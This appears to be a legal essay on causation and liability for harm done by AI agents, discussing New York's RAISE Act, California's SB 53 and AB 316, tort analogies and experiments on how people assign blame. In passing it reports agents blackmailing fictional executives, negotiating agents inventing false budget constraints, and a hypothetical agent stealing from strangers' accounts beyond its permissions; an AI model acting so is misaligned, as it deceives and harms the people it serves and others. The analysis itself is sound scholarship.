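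An early version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, had a clause on harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor". Such harm would count as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the person to inflict it. MultiState's guide to the bill, *The RAISE Act*, described this clause as a clarification.

This wording is about increased risk, so it is easier to satisfy than the but-for test. Suppose a would-be attacker had a 2% chance of success without the model and a 3% chance with it. Under the probability-of-causation formula and its assumptions, there is a one-in-three chance that the model made the difference to a successful attack, which falls short of the civil standard. But the model made success 50% more likely, and a court could well call that increase substantial.

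The legislature passed a much more demanding clause in June 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a harm inflicted by an intervening person counted only if it met three conditions:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing the harm about;
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
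- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

The last condition resembles the comparison with careful conduct in negligence cases. The word "probable" in the middle condition could have excluded most catastrophes. Releasing a model to millions of people may give one of them the means to commit mass murder without making mass murder a probable consequence of the release. Under Learned Hand's formula, by contrast, a small chance of an enormous loss can be enough to make conduct careless.

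Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the earlier text and omitted the clause on intervening human actors. The clause is also absent from the official text, the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

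The replacement copies the definition of "catastrophic risk" in California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, one of the most powerful AI models, will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

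Both laws exclude lawful activity of the federal government, whatever the model contributed. They also exclude harm that a model caused together with other software, if the model did not materially contribute, and information that was already publicly available in a substantially similar form. California's legislators added that last exclusion, among others, to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

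The public-information exclusion applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, the general-purpose kind of model on which chatbots run. A developer can therefore point to a library or a website. It cannot argue, at least for information, that a competitor's chatbot would have provided the same thing.

### One attack under each wording

Suppose a man releases a chemical weapon in a train station and kills 120 people. He had failed for months until a frontier model helped him.

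| What the model and developer did | Early RAISE bill | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 and RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert help that was not public; the developer left out a standard filter | counts | counts only if the attack was a probable consequence | counts if the risk was foreseeable |
| The same help; the developer had every reasonable safeguard and the man got around them | counts | does not count | counts if the risk was foreseeable |
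| Instructions already on public websites | counts if the model made the attack substantially easier | probably does not count | does not count |

The middle row shows the largest difference between the June 2025 text and the others. Under that text, a careful developer is relieved because it could not reasonably have prevented the attack. Under the current definition, the developer's care does not affect whether the event counts as catastrophic. That makes sense for a law about assessing and reporting danger, because regulators also want to hear about attacks that got past good safeguards.

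Neither law defines "material," so it is unclear how large a contribution must be to qualify. The Supreme Court raised the same problem in *Burrage*. The phrase does work better than the but-for test in the double-shutdown case. If the blackout caused enough damage, each agent could have materially contributed to it even though neither command was necessary.

Human involvement can still take an event outside the definition. If an attacker closely directs a hacking agent at every step, the agent is under human supervision, so the attack falls outside the part of the definition that covers cyberattacks. If the attacker only gives the agent a target and leaves it to work alone, the attack is probably covered. The developer may have been equally careless in both cases. The rule for weapons has no condition about human supervision.

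None of these wordings determines whether victims can recover money. The June 2025 version banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, its term for disasters on this scale, so the clause on intervening actors affected which models they could release. The amended law dropped that ban, and the definition now mainly affects what large developers must assess, publish and report. New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

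New York's law gives victims no right to sue over violations, but it does not affect their rights under existing law. It also leaves developers free to argue that another person was responsible for the harm. Whether that argument succeeds depends on ordinary tort law, including section 34 where courts follow it.

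## Whether an AI system's own behavior can relieve the people behind it

In the theft case, the user never told the agent to steal, so the developer has no human thief to blame but could try to blame the agent. Air Canada tried something similar after its website chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral at full fare and claim a discount afterward. The airline refused the discount and called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this claim and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California legislators.

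The airline was wrong about the chatbot's legal status. A better version of its argument leaves legal status out and borrows the principle that a later voluntary act can relieve the people who acted earlier:

1. A later act that is free, deliberate and informed ends the liability of people whose conduct came before it.
2. The AI system's harmful act came later, and no person chose it.
3. That act was free, deliberate and informed in the sense the rule requires.
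4. So the earlier person's liability ends.

### Whether the rule covers the case

The rule about later voluntary acts is sensible, since few people would want a shop to pay for every crime committed with a kitchen knife it sold. But it did not protect the decorator who left a door unlocked, because the risk of theft was what made leaving it unlocked careless. Likewise, a developer that leaves out a check on transfers is careless because the agent might move money it shouldn't. The developer would lose a claim based on that omission even if the agent were a human being.

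The rule could still help someone whose carelessness concerned a different danger. Suppose the user carelessly gave the agent his banking password, which put his own savings at risk, and the agent used that login to get into other people's accounts and steal from them. If the agent's theft counts as a voluntary act, the user has a decent argument that he is not liable for it.

### Whether anyone chose the theft

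Some experimental evidence supports the claim that no person chose the act. In *The Phantom Agent*, a white paper from Stanford's CodeX center, Gervais and Nay (2026) describe 50 trials in which an agent had to build a small server with a login system. They repeatedly disrupted its work by removing software it needed, denying it access to files or corrupting its settings. The agent almost never just repeated a command that had failed. It tried other methods, sometimes switching to another programming language, and never replaced the goal with a different one.

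In a second experiment, pairs of agents negotiating 100 software licenses invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that nobody had given them. The people who set up the experiment chose the agents' goals but not these lies.

These are small experiments in artificial settings. An event that never occurs in *n* independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so an agent that never changed its goal in 50 trials might still do so up to about 6% of the time.

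Kim argues that what people call autonomy in AI is automation, since a person has to conceive, plan and configure a computation before it can run unattended. If a self-driving car leaves the road, the cause is the values of its parameters, which came from the choice of model, the training data and the learning algorithm. On this view, AI is an intermediate step between human conduct and the injury. Human control remains but is spread among many people, and a court that calls the system autonomous may stop looking for them.

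Kim was writing in 2023, before agents with access to bank accounts were common, and one of the supporting points is less convincing now. Kim is right that a system cannot break the mathematical rules of its own training, but it can disregard an instruction in English. Some agents blackmailed fictional executives after their developer had told them not to.

Kim's main point still holds. Nobody chose the theft, but many people made choices that affected how likely it was. The same is true of a brake failure, and car companies are still held responsible for bad brakes.

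The transfer of money came after the release, but this also helps the developer less than it seems to, because the system's tendency to make such transfers dates from training. An employer, by contrast, does not create the character an employee brings to the job.

### Whether the agent acted freely

The case for calling the theft free, deliberate and informed starts from the fact that courts infer people's intent from their conduct, since they cannot observe it directly. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) treats intentionality as a pattern of behavior marked by purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. Suppose the log shows that the agent identified the accounts as belonging to strangers, planned to empty them, and tried another way in when the first one failed. Nobody threatened it, and it made no mistake about whose money it was.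 A person who did the same would almost certainly be guilty of theft.

"Free" is the hardest of the three conditions for an AI system to meet. Porter and colleagues deny that an AI system could have chosen not to act as it did. A simpler, less metaphysical argument is that the developer trained the agent to pursue whatever goal it receives, and the user supplied the goal. Chiappetta and Mahari hold that the properties in their definition, such as purposefulness, depend on design choices, so a developer that cites them in its defense is citing results of its own decisions.

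Gervais and Nay also define legal intent by behavior and function, but their definition doesn't relieve the developer of responsibility either. They treat intent as a tool for deciding who should be responsible, so a court can call an agent's conduct intentional for some purposes and not others. For example, a court can treat a negotiating agent's offer as intentional so that the other side can hold the company to the deal, but releasing the company because an agent's theft was intentional would shift responsibility to the agent, which cannot bear it.

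*Legal Causation and AI* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on private law, identifies opacity and autonomy as the two core problems that AI poses for legal causation. It also warns that if AI can count as an intervening agent, people could avoid liability by using it. A company that employs a human clerk usually pays when the clerk cheats a customer in the course of work. Suppose it replaces the clerk with an AI agent that commits the same fraud. According to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, the company could not be vicariously liable for the agent's conduct under English law. If that conduct also broke the chain of causation, the company would pay nothing, because the law would treat the agent like a person for causation but not for vicarious liability.

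Even if the agent acted freely, that could relieve people only of liability for what they did beforehand. A user who watched the agent open a stranger's account and did nothing is liable, if at all, for failing to act at that moment.

### The theft as a freak event

A developer could drop the comparison with a person and argue that the theft was an extraordinary event, like a lightning strike. Courts sometimes relieve a careless person of liability when an extraordinary natural event intervenes, and nobody has to show that the event was a free act. This argument also avoids the complaint that victims cannot sue the agent, since courts grant this relief even though victims cannot sue a natural event.

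A developer's strongest case for relief would be something like this. It runs the agent a million times before release and the agent never steals, but a year later one customer's agent empties a bank account. A million clean runs rule out only theft rates above about 3 in a million. If customers have run the agent ten million times, the tests were compatible with up to about 30 thefts, so the theft could be extraordinary for the customer without being unusual for the company.

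The comparison also fails because lightning comes from outside the product. If a boiler explodes because of a rare flaw in the metal, the manufacturer may be able to show that it took every reasonable precaution, but it cannot call the flaw an outside event. The agent's tendencies are likewise part of the product. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, and one that turned a harmless command into a transfer would be a closer match to lightning.

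Rarity is still relevant. A developer that found no thefts in a million runs has good evidence that it was careful and could not have foreseen a theft. It can use that evidence to dispute breach and foreseeability whether or not the agent counts as an independent cause.

### Animals, employees, contractors and children

The law already deals with several kinds of actor that behave in ways the responsible person did not choose.

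| Actor | Who usually answers for the harm | Result in the theft case |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | its owner or keeper, in some cases without fault | the developer, if it runs the agent and knew of the tendency |
| Employee | the employer, unless the employee had abandoned the work | the user, or the developer if it counts as the employer |
| Independent contractor | the contractor, and only exceptionally the person who hired it | nobody, unless the developer counts as the contractor |
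| Child | the child, and a parent who supervised carelessly | whoever ignored a warning sign |

A person hurt by a dog can't sue the dog. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that the victim sues its owner or keeper. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the owner of a wild animal is liable for physical injuries it causes, however careful the owner was. The owner of a dog is liable without fault only if the owner knew, or had reason to know, that the dog had dangerous tendencies abnormal for its kind.

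A developer whose agent stole in 4 of 1,000 test runs knew it had a tendency to steal. Whether that tendency is abnormal depends on how other agents behave. If every agent on the market steals at that rate, it isn't abnormal, but then it would make more sense to treat agents like wild animals. The keeper would be the developer if the agent runs on the developer's computers, and perhaps the user if it runs on the user's own. The liability rules for animals cover physical harm, so strangers the agent steals from could use them only as an analogy.

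Employers can be liable even for employees' strange behavior. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship at night turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock, which flooded its tanks and damaged it. A federal appeals court made the government pay. An employer is not liable if the employee was on what lawyers call a frolic, a substantial departure from the job for the employee's own purposes. The agent in the theft case had no purposes of its own in this sense. It stole to make money for the user, so if the user is the employer, the theft falls within the job and the user is liable.

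That result is hard on a blameless user, because the developer trained the agent and decided what it could do unsupervised, which is most of what an employer does. Courts face a similar problem when one firm lends a worker to another, and they often ask which firm controlled the work that caused the harm. In the theft case, that test points to the developer, unless the user was directing the agent step by step.

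Someone who hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for how the contractor does the job. Treating the AI agent as the contractor is the analogy that helps the user most, but the victim of a careless builder can sue the builder, whereas an AI agent has no money and no legal existence. The analogy works better if the developer is the contractor and the agent is one of its workers. The user has then hired a company to make money for him, and the company is liable for how it does that.

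At common law, parents are liable for a child's wrongs if they knew the child was likely to hurt someone and failed to supervise, but not merely because they are parents. If the same rule applied in the theft case, a developer that saw thefts in testing and did nothing would be liable, and a user who had no warning would not.

Criminal law has a harsher rule for an adult who sends a child to commit a crime, and treats the adult as the one who committed it. Gervais and Nay accept that this "innocent agent" rule might fit a simple AI system used as an instrument. It would fit a user who told an AI agent to hack bank accounts, but not one who only asked it for money.

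In all four models, the actor's independent action alone does not leave the victim with no one to sue. The contractor rule comes closest, but it excuses the person who hired the contractor largely because someone else is liable.

### Three proposals from 2026

In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

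*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) uses this case to show how courts could sort AI harms by the relationship between the person's plan and the agent's conduct. In pure tool use, the person controls every step, so the usual rules on defective products and warnings apply. In collaborative planning, either the person sets a goal and the agent works out the steps, or the agent gives advice and the person acts on it. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues an aim the person never endorsed.

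The court would classify the harmful step, not the whole incident, by putting four questions to the log. In the theft case the answers would be as follows:

| Yao's question | Answer in the theft case |
|---|---|
| Did a person set an overall goal? | Yes, to make money |
| Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect the goal to the harmful step? | Yes, the stolen money served the goal |
| Was the step within the agent's declared scope and permissions? | No, nobody gave it permission to use strangers' accounts |
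| Did it cross a high-risk boundary without asking for confirmation? | Yes |

If an agent uses unauthorized means to pursue the user's own goal, that counts as collaborative planning, however bad the means. Yao then applies the contractor rule, under which the user is not liable unless he controlled or knowingly approved the means. Liability should go to the developer or deployer that gave the agent so much freedom. If the agent had instead started publishing attacks on somebody for reasons unrelated to making money, that would be drift. The user would again not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

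The rule on frolics is an odd fit here because it releases the employer but leaves the employee liable, and an AI agent can't be liable. Yao therefore has to bring in product liability to find a defendant. It may also be hard to tell a bad method from a new goal when the original goal is as broad as making money. But the contractor category seems likely to be the usual one if agents behave as they did in Gervais and Nay's 50 trials, where they kept the same goal while constantly changing their methods.

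All this depends on the log, which the developer or deployer usually controls. Yao would let courts treat missing or doctored logs as evidence of a defective design and shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled them.

Gervais and Nay draw on some of the same legal materials but reach a different result. They argue that someone who delegates discretion bears the risk of how the agent uses it, so greater autonomy increases the delegator's liability. "Make money" is a very broad instruction, and the theft served it. By their reasoning, the user is liable, or the business that deployed the agent is, if it counts as the one delegating. Yao considers the same instruction and concludes that the user is not liable.

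The two papers differ because Yao treats the agent as a contractor and Gervais and Nay treat it more like an employee. Gervais and Nay's reason is that whoever deploys an agent is often better placed than outsiders to know its limits. That is convincing for a bank that puts an agent in charge of customer accounts, but much less so for a man who downloaded an app, and Yao's answer seems fairer to him.

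Gervais and Nay also say that autonomy does not by itself create a gap in responsibility. They find criminal law the hardest area, since often nobody intended the specific harm, and they propose looking at the decision to deploy the agent. Recklessness requires only that someone consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and a company that knows its agents pursue goals persistently may be doing that when it releases them into finance or healthcare. Declining to test the agent would not necessarily protect the company, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

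Mukherjee and Chang think that an AI system's autonomy protects the people behind it under current law. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system launches smaller agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was too general to show that he intended the copying or knew about it, and he could not supervise the agents. The developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

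One proposal is to use the system's conduct as evidence about the humans. Courts would treat how the system pursued goals as a stand-in for intent, what it predicted for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. They would then place these stand-ins on a causal graph connecting developers, fine-tuners (firms that adapt an existing model), deployers and users.

The safety features are the most useful of the three in the theft case, because people decided to leave out the check on transfers. The other two need more care. If the log shows that the agent predicted the account holders would lose their savings, that shows a lot about the agent but very little about what anyone at the developer foresaw. It becomes evidence against the developer only if something connects the prediction to the developer, such as similar predictions in test logs that its staff had read.

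Mukherjee and Chang find a precedent for liability without legal personality in Roman law. Masters were liable for business conducted by enslaved people, who were not legal persons. A master was fully liable if he had ordered the transaction. Otherwise, his liability was limited to the value of a fund he had entrusted to the enslaved person. On that model, a user who gave his AI agent a $500 budget would owe at most $500 unless he had ordered the transaction. But the Roman rule concerned commercial dealings, and the strangers in the theft case never agreed to deal with anyone.

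### What California's AB 316 bars and what it leaves

A California statute bars defendants from making the four-step argument. Governor Newsom signed AB 316 on October 13, 2025, and it is now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. It covers any defendant, including a deployer, who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The statute defines AI broadly, including machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy that infer from their input how to generate outputs (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

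Under the statute, defendants may still raise any other affirmative defense, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may offer other evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Comparative fault is the share of blame that a court assigns to each party.

The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill. They said they understood its aim but feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, even when it was relevant to causation or to someone else's fault. The Senate amended the bill on September 2, 2025, to clarify which defenses and evidence remained available, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses.

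The following table applies the section's wording to things the developer might say in the theft case. It is not based on any court's reading of the section.

| The developer's argument | Likely treatment under section 1714.46 |
|---|---|
| "The agent decided to steal by itself, so we are not liable." | barred |
| "The agent would have stolen the money even with a reasonable check on transfers." | allowed, as evidence on causation |
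| "Nobody could have foreseen that it would take money from strangers." | allowed, as evidence on foreseeability |
| "The user saw it happening and did nothing." | allowed, as evidence of another person's fault |
| "Half of the fault belongs to the agent." | probably barred, since the agent is not a legal person |

The first and third arguments can rest on the same facts. A developer that is barred from calling its agent an independent cause can still have an expert testify that the agent's behavior was unprecedented and impossible to predict. The freak-event argument therefore remains available to the extent that it concerns foreseeability. Defendants can find some support in the bill's own history, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) opens by observing that autonomous systems can behave in ways that developers and deployers cannot foresee.

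There is another reason to doubt how much the section changes. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the defense, and described the bill as ruling it out in advance. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 post from the law firm Jones Walker, calls the statute narrow and cites no ruling that applies it.

As Lee and colleagues point out, AB 316 does not create strict liability. The strangers still have to prove a claim against someone. If the developer took every reasonable precaution, the user had no reason to expect a theft, and a court decides that software is not a product, the law does not help the strangers.

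## How people divide causation between humans and AI in experiments

If the theft case went to trial in an American civil court, a jury would usually decide who caused the loss. Hart and Honoré held that courts mostly use the same common-sense idea of a cause as everyone else. If they were right, ordinary people's judgments are some guide to what a jury would decide, though those judgments do not settle what the law should be.

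Psychologists already knew a good deal about how people pick a cause when several humans contribute to a harm. Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) describe an experiment in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* in which one person told another to do something harmful. Participants judged the person who did it more causally responsible, and more blameworthy, than the person who gave the instruction. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) found in *The good, the bad, and the timely* that when two people do the same thing one after the other, observers tend to name the later one as the cause. That tendency nearly vanishes if only the earlier person broke a norm, even one unrelated to the harm. Lagnado and Channon (2008) found that people rate intended and foreseeable acts as more causal than unintended ones.

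In the theft case, all of these findings point to the AI agent, which acted last, broke the law, and took the money on purpose, at least in the sense that it planned to.

### Who decided to hack the bank

Carro and Lagnado tested this on adults in the UK and the US recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. In their version of the theft case, a user named Henry Brown asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly", and it hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank. Participants rated Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each of them, which is close to the but-for question.

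On average, the 50 participants in Study 1 rated the AI higher than Brown for causality (80.4 against 42.2), blame (78.4 against 45.0) and foreseeability (67.9 against 38.1). Of their explanations, 26% mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned a broken norm.

Both contributions are necessary in the theft case, so both but-for estimates should be zero. Participants instead put the chance of the losses at 16.1 without the AI and 38.3 without Brown. They may have imagined a replacement, since the story mentions that millions of people use the system and somebody else could have made the same request. This is again the problem of choosing a comparison, and participants seem to have chosen one without being told to.

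The story's wording may also have raised the AI's ratings. It describes how the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" to hack the bank. In a real trial, lawyers would argue over whether that was a fair description of the log.

In Study 2, Carro and Lagnado varied which decisions were made by Brown, the human, and which by the AI. When Brown told the AI to make money by hacking the bank, participants rated him at 82.0 for causality and the AI at 62.2. When he asked only for money, they rated him at 50.9 and the AI at 79.5. In another version, he told the AI about his political ambitions without asking for anything, and it decided for itself that it wanted money and hacked the bank to get it. The ratings hardly changed, at 48.0 for Brown and 78.1 for the AI.

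Most of the change therefore came at the line between misuse and misalignment, and how independent the AI was beyond that line made little difference. Oddly, a man who only talked about his plans got nearly the same causal rating as a man who set the goal, even though a court would find it much harder to call the first man careless.

The misuse version also breaks the pattern in the experiment with two humans, because the person who gave the order got the higher rating. Carro and Lagnado suggest that a human accomplice can refuse an order, whereas participants thought the AI had little freedom to do so. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how much control participants thought Brown had.

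### The same act by a human and by an AI

Study 3 swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown hacked the bank. Comparing the results with those of Study 2 shows how people rate a human and an AI for the same contribution.

| Contribution | Causality rating if a human makes it | Causality rating if an AI makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the other to hack the bank | 82.0 | 56.3 |
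| Hacks the bank after being told to | 84.4 | 62.2 |
| Tells the other to make money | 50.9 | 27.4 |
| Chooses hacking as the way to make money | 92.7 | 79.5 |

In every row, people rate a human as more of a cause than an AI that did the same thing. In the theft case, they rate the AI as more of a cause than the user, but they would rate a human in the AI's place even higher.

The swapped stories are less natural than the originals. People rarely need an AI to tell them to make money, and one of the stories calls the AI "rogue", a word that no version of the original uses for Brown. Details like these could explain some of the gap in the table.

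The paper also has some numerical slips. It reports that 159 people signed up for Study 2 but lists 162 in the final sample. Some tests in Study 3 include more people than the study kept, and a few means in the text differ from those in the tables by about two points. None of these slips changes which rating is higher.

### Adding a developer and taking the AI apart

Studies 4 and 5 add more parties to the scenario. In the misuse version of Study 4, the developer had discovered in testing that its system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest attacks on it, but released the system anyway to beat its competitors. Participants rated Brown at 85.7 for causality, the developer at 77.9 and the AI at 54.3. In the version with a harmless goal, the developer had not done adequate security tests, and Brown left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping.

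In Study 5, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the steps and an "agentic tool" that carried them out. The following table covers only the versions in which Brown asked for money and the AI chose to hack the bank.

| Study | People | What the story adds | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | nothing | 42.2 | 80.4 | |
| 2 | 56 | Brown wanted money for a political campaign | 50.9 | 79.5 | |
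| 4 | 78 | a careless developer and an absent user | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| 5 | 80 | the AI has two components | 25.0 | model 68.7, tool 78.4 | |

Carro and Lagnado compare Study 4 with Study 2 and conclude that adding a developer lowers people's ratings of the user but leaves their ratings of the AI largely unaffected. The evidence for this is weak. The AI's rating also fell, by about 6 points, compared with 13 for the user, and they found no significant difference between the two falls. Participants in Study 2 were also told about the political campaign, while those in Study 4 were not. Study 1 is a closer match to Study 4, and the user's rating there was only 4 points higher, which could easily be chance in samples this small.

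Participants held the developer responsible even though it was the party furthest from the bank. They rated its causality about as high as the AI's and its blame higher (82.2 against 68.5). These blame ratings come from the paper's appendix, but one sentence in the discussion seems to reverse their order.

Carro and Lagnado see their results as evidence against a "responsibility gap", the idea that nobody can properly answer for what a sufficiently autonomous system does. The ratings show that people still hold humans responsible, but not whether doing so is fair, which is what philosophers who worry about the gap are asking.

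In the misuse version of Study 4, people's causal judgments were far from what the but-for test would give. Participants thought the losses would have been fairly likely without Brown (58.8) and unlikely without the AI (23.8), yet they rated Brown as much the greater cause. A juror who thinks this way and is instructed on the but-for test has to answer a different question from the one that comes naturally.

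In Study 5, which gave a firmer and stranger result, Brown's rating fell from 50.9 to 25.0 when the same AI had two named parts. The fall is probably too large to be chance even when measured from the 42.2 in Study 1, although the two studies had different participants, and those in Study 5 were older on average. When Brown had ordered the hacking himself, splitting the AI made no significant difference to his ratings.

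Under the but-for test, splitting the AI into a model and a tool should make no difference to Brown. The formula L = U ∧ A becomes L = U ∧ M ∧ T, where M is the model's contribution and T is the tool's, and his instruction is as necessary as before. Carro and Lagnado connect the fall in Brown's rating to earlier evidence that people hold each party less responsible when an outcome is overdetermined. That explanation doesn't fit this story, because the model and the tool were both needed. They also suggest, more plausibly, that people spread responsibility over however many parties are in the story, even though they weren't asked to divide a fixed total.

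The AI's own rating fell from 79.5 to 73.5 when they split the AI into a model and a tool and averaged the two ratings. They report a larger fall, to 68.7, but that is the model's rating alone.

The same effect could influence a jury. Brown's lawyer would want a diagram that divides the system into as many parts as possible, such as a model, a planner, a memory and a browser, perhaps from four companies. If a developer wanted to blame Brown, its lawyer would prefer to call the whole system "the assistant".

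### Why experiments on cars and therapists disagree

Other experiments conflict on whether people blame machines more than humans. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) showed 198 people, and then another 317, stories in which either a human driver or an automated car made a mistake and crashed. Participants blamed the machine more than the human for the same mistake and rated it as more of a cause. They also thought machines were more likely to make such mistakes, so surprise at the failure of a highly competent driver does not explain the result. People may hold machines to a higher standard.

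*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) studied cars with two drivers, human or machine, where one drives and the other is supposed to step in. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When both made errors, they blamed the machine less than the human. A machine that drove badly got an average rating of 68.0 if its backup was another machine and 57.2 if its backup was a person. This reduction in blame for the machine disappeared in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

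Elaine Herzberg's death also involved failures by both the machine and the human, since the car failed to stop and the safety driver failed to brake. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore be too lenient with the makers of such cars, and suggest federal safety rules may be needed.

In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado asked 298 people about a patient who harmed herself after talking to either a human or an AI therapist. They had expected participants to blame the AI more, but found no difference between the two therapists in causality or blame. Participants rated an uncaring human therapist as much more of a cause than the therapist's trainer, but did not draw the same distinction between the AI therapist and its developer. Being closest to the harm may matter less when the closest party is a machine that somebody designed.

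According to Carro and Lagnado, *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision in a story set in agriculture. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports that people assigned similar levels of blame and causal responsibility to humans and AI systems that make or advise on bail decisions.

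The findings conflict partly because experiments can compare an AI either with the human working beside it or with a human doing the same job. These comparisons can give different results. In Carro and Lagnado's theft story, participants judged the AI to be more of a cause than the user but less of a cause than a human hacker in the same role.

The results also seem to depend on whether the story contains a human at fault. Franklin and colleagues described a machine driving alone, so there was no careless person in the car to take the blame. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blaming one party more meant blaming the other less, whether the parties were humans or machines. In their studies, blame depended on who had broken a norm and did not differ between humans and machines. That conflicts with the finding that machines receive less blame in shared cars, so fault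 alone cannot explain all the results.

Formal control probably affects blame as well. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, people mainly blame the driver of a partly automated car even when they accept that the driver was poorly placed to react. When the car has no steering wheel, pedals or other means of overriding it, they shift responsibility to the vehicle or its manufacturer. If this carries over to AI agents, adding a stop button could move blame from the developer to the user, even when no user could realistically press it in time.

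### Mock jurors who cannot blame the AI

A court cannot work out shares from separate ratings alone. In Study 1, the ratings of 80.4 and 42.2 add up to more than 100, and converting them to shares of 66% and 34% would assume that participants meant them as proportions of a whole. A jury that assigns percentages of fault must divide a fixed total, and it cannot assign any fault to the AI.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens to the AI's share of fault. They taught 199 Americans simplified legal tests for carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeability. Each person then read two stories, such as one about lost business data, and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of those who passed the attention checks, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one story.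 The AI received no fault in about three quarters of the individual answers.

Participants attributed much less to the AI here than in Carro and Lagnado's experiments. Both the stories and the task differed. Participants here had just learned a legal idea of fault, and they had to divide a fixed number of points among the AI, people and companies.

Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. If people had thought of the AI as the company's responsibility, they should have moved the AI's share to the company. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of that share went to the victim or the user. Much of this could be rescaling, in which everyone else's share grows in proportion. But in 27% of the answers, the victim or the user ended up with more than rescaling would give them.

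One participant originally assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI removed, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell even though the AI was its own product. If the loss were $100,000 and the court reduced the victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the victim would collect at most $75,000. If the company had taken over the AI's share, the maximum would have been $90,000.

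These participants answered questions about invented people, alone and online. Real jurors hear witnesses for days and have to agree on a verdict, and that process might correct such shifts or make them larger.

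## Degrees of causation and shares of liability

Courts that divide liability weigh how careless each party's conduct was and how much it contributed to the harm. The second factor makes sense only if one cause can contribute more than another, and philosophers disagree about whether this is possible.

### Whether one cause can be more of a cause than another

If one company puts 80% of the waste into a river and another puts in 20%, most people would say the first contributed more to the damage. The legal philosopher Michael Moore takes such judgments literally and holds that causation itself comes in degrees. Braham and van Hees start from the NESS test and adapt a measure of voting power, which compares people by how often a group's success depends on them.

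Alex Kaiserman takes a middle position. He thinks that the causes of a harm bring it about together, so none is more of a cause than another, but some may contribute more than others. Similarly, when a group of people surrounds a tree, nobody surrounds it more than anyone else, but some may contribute more to surrounding it. He thinks a wrongdoer should be liable only to the degree that they contributed to the harm.

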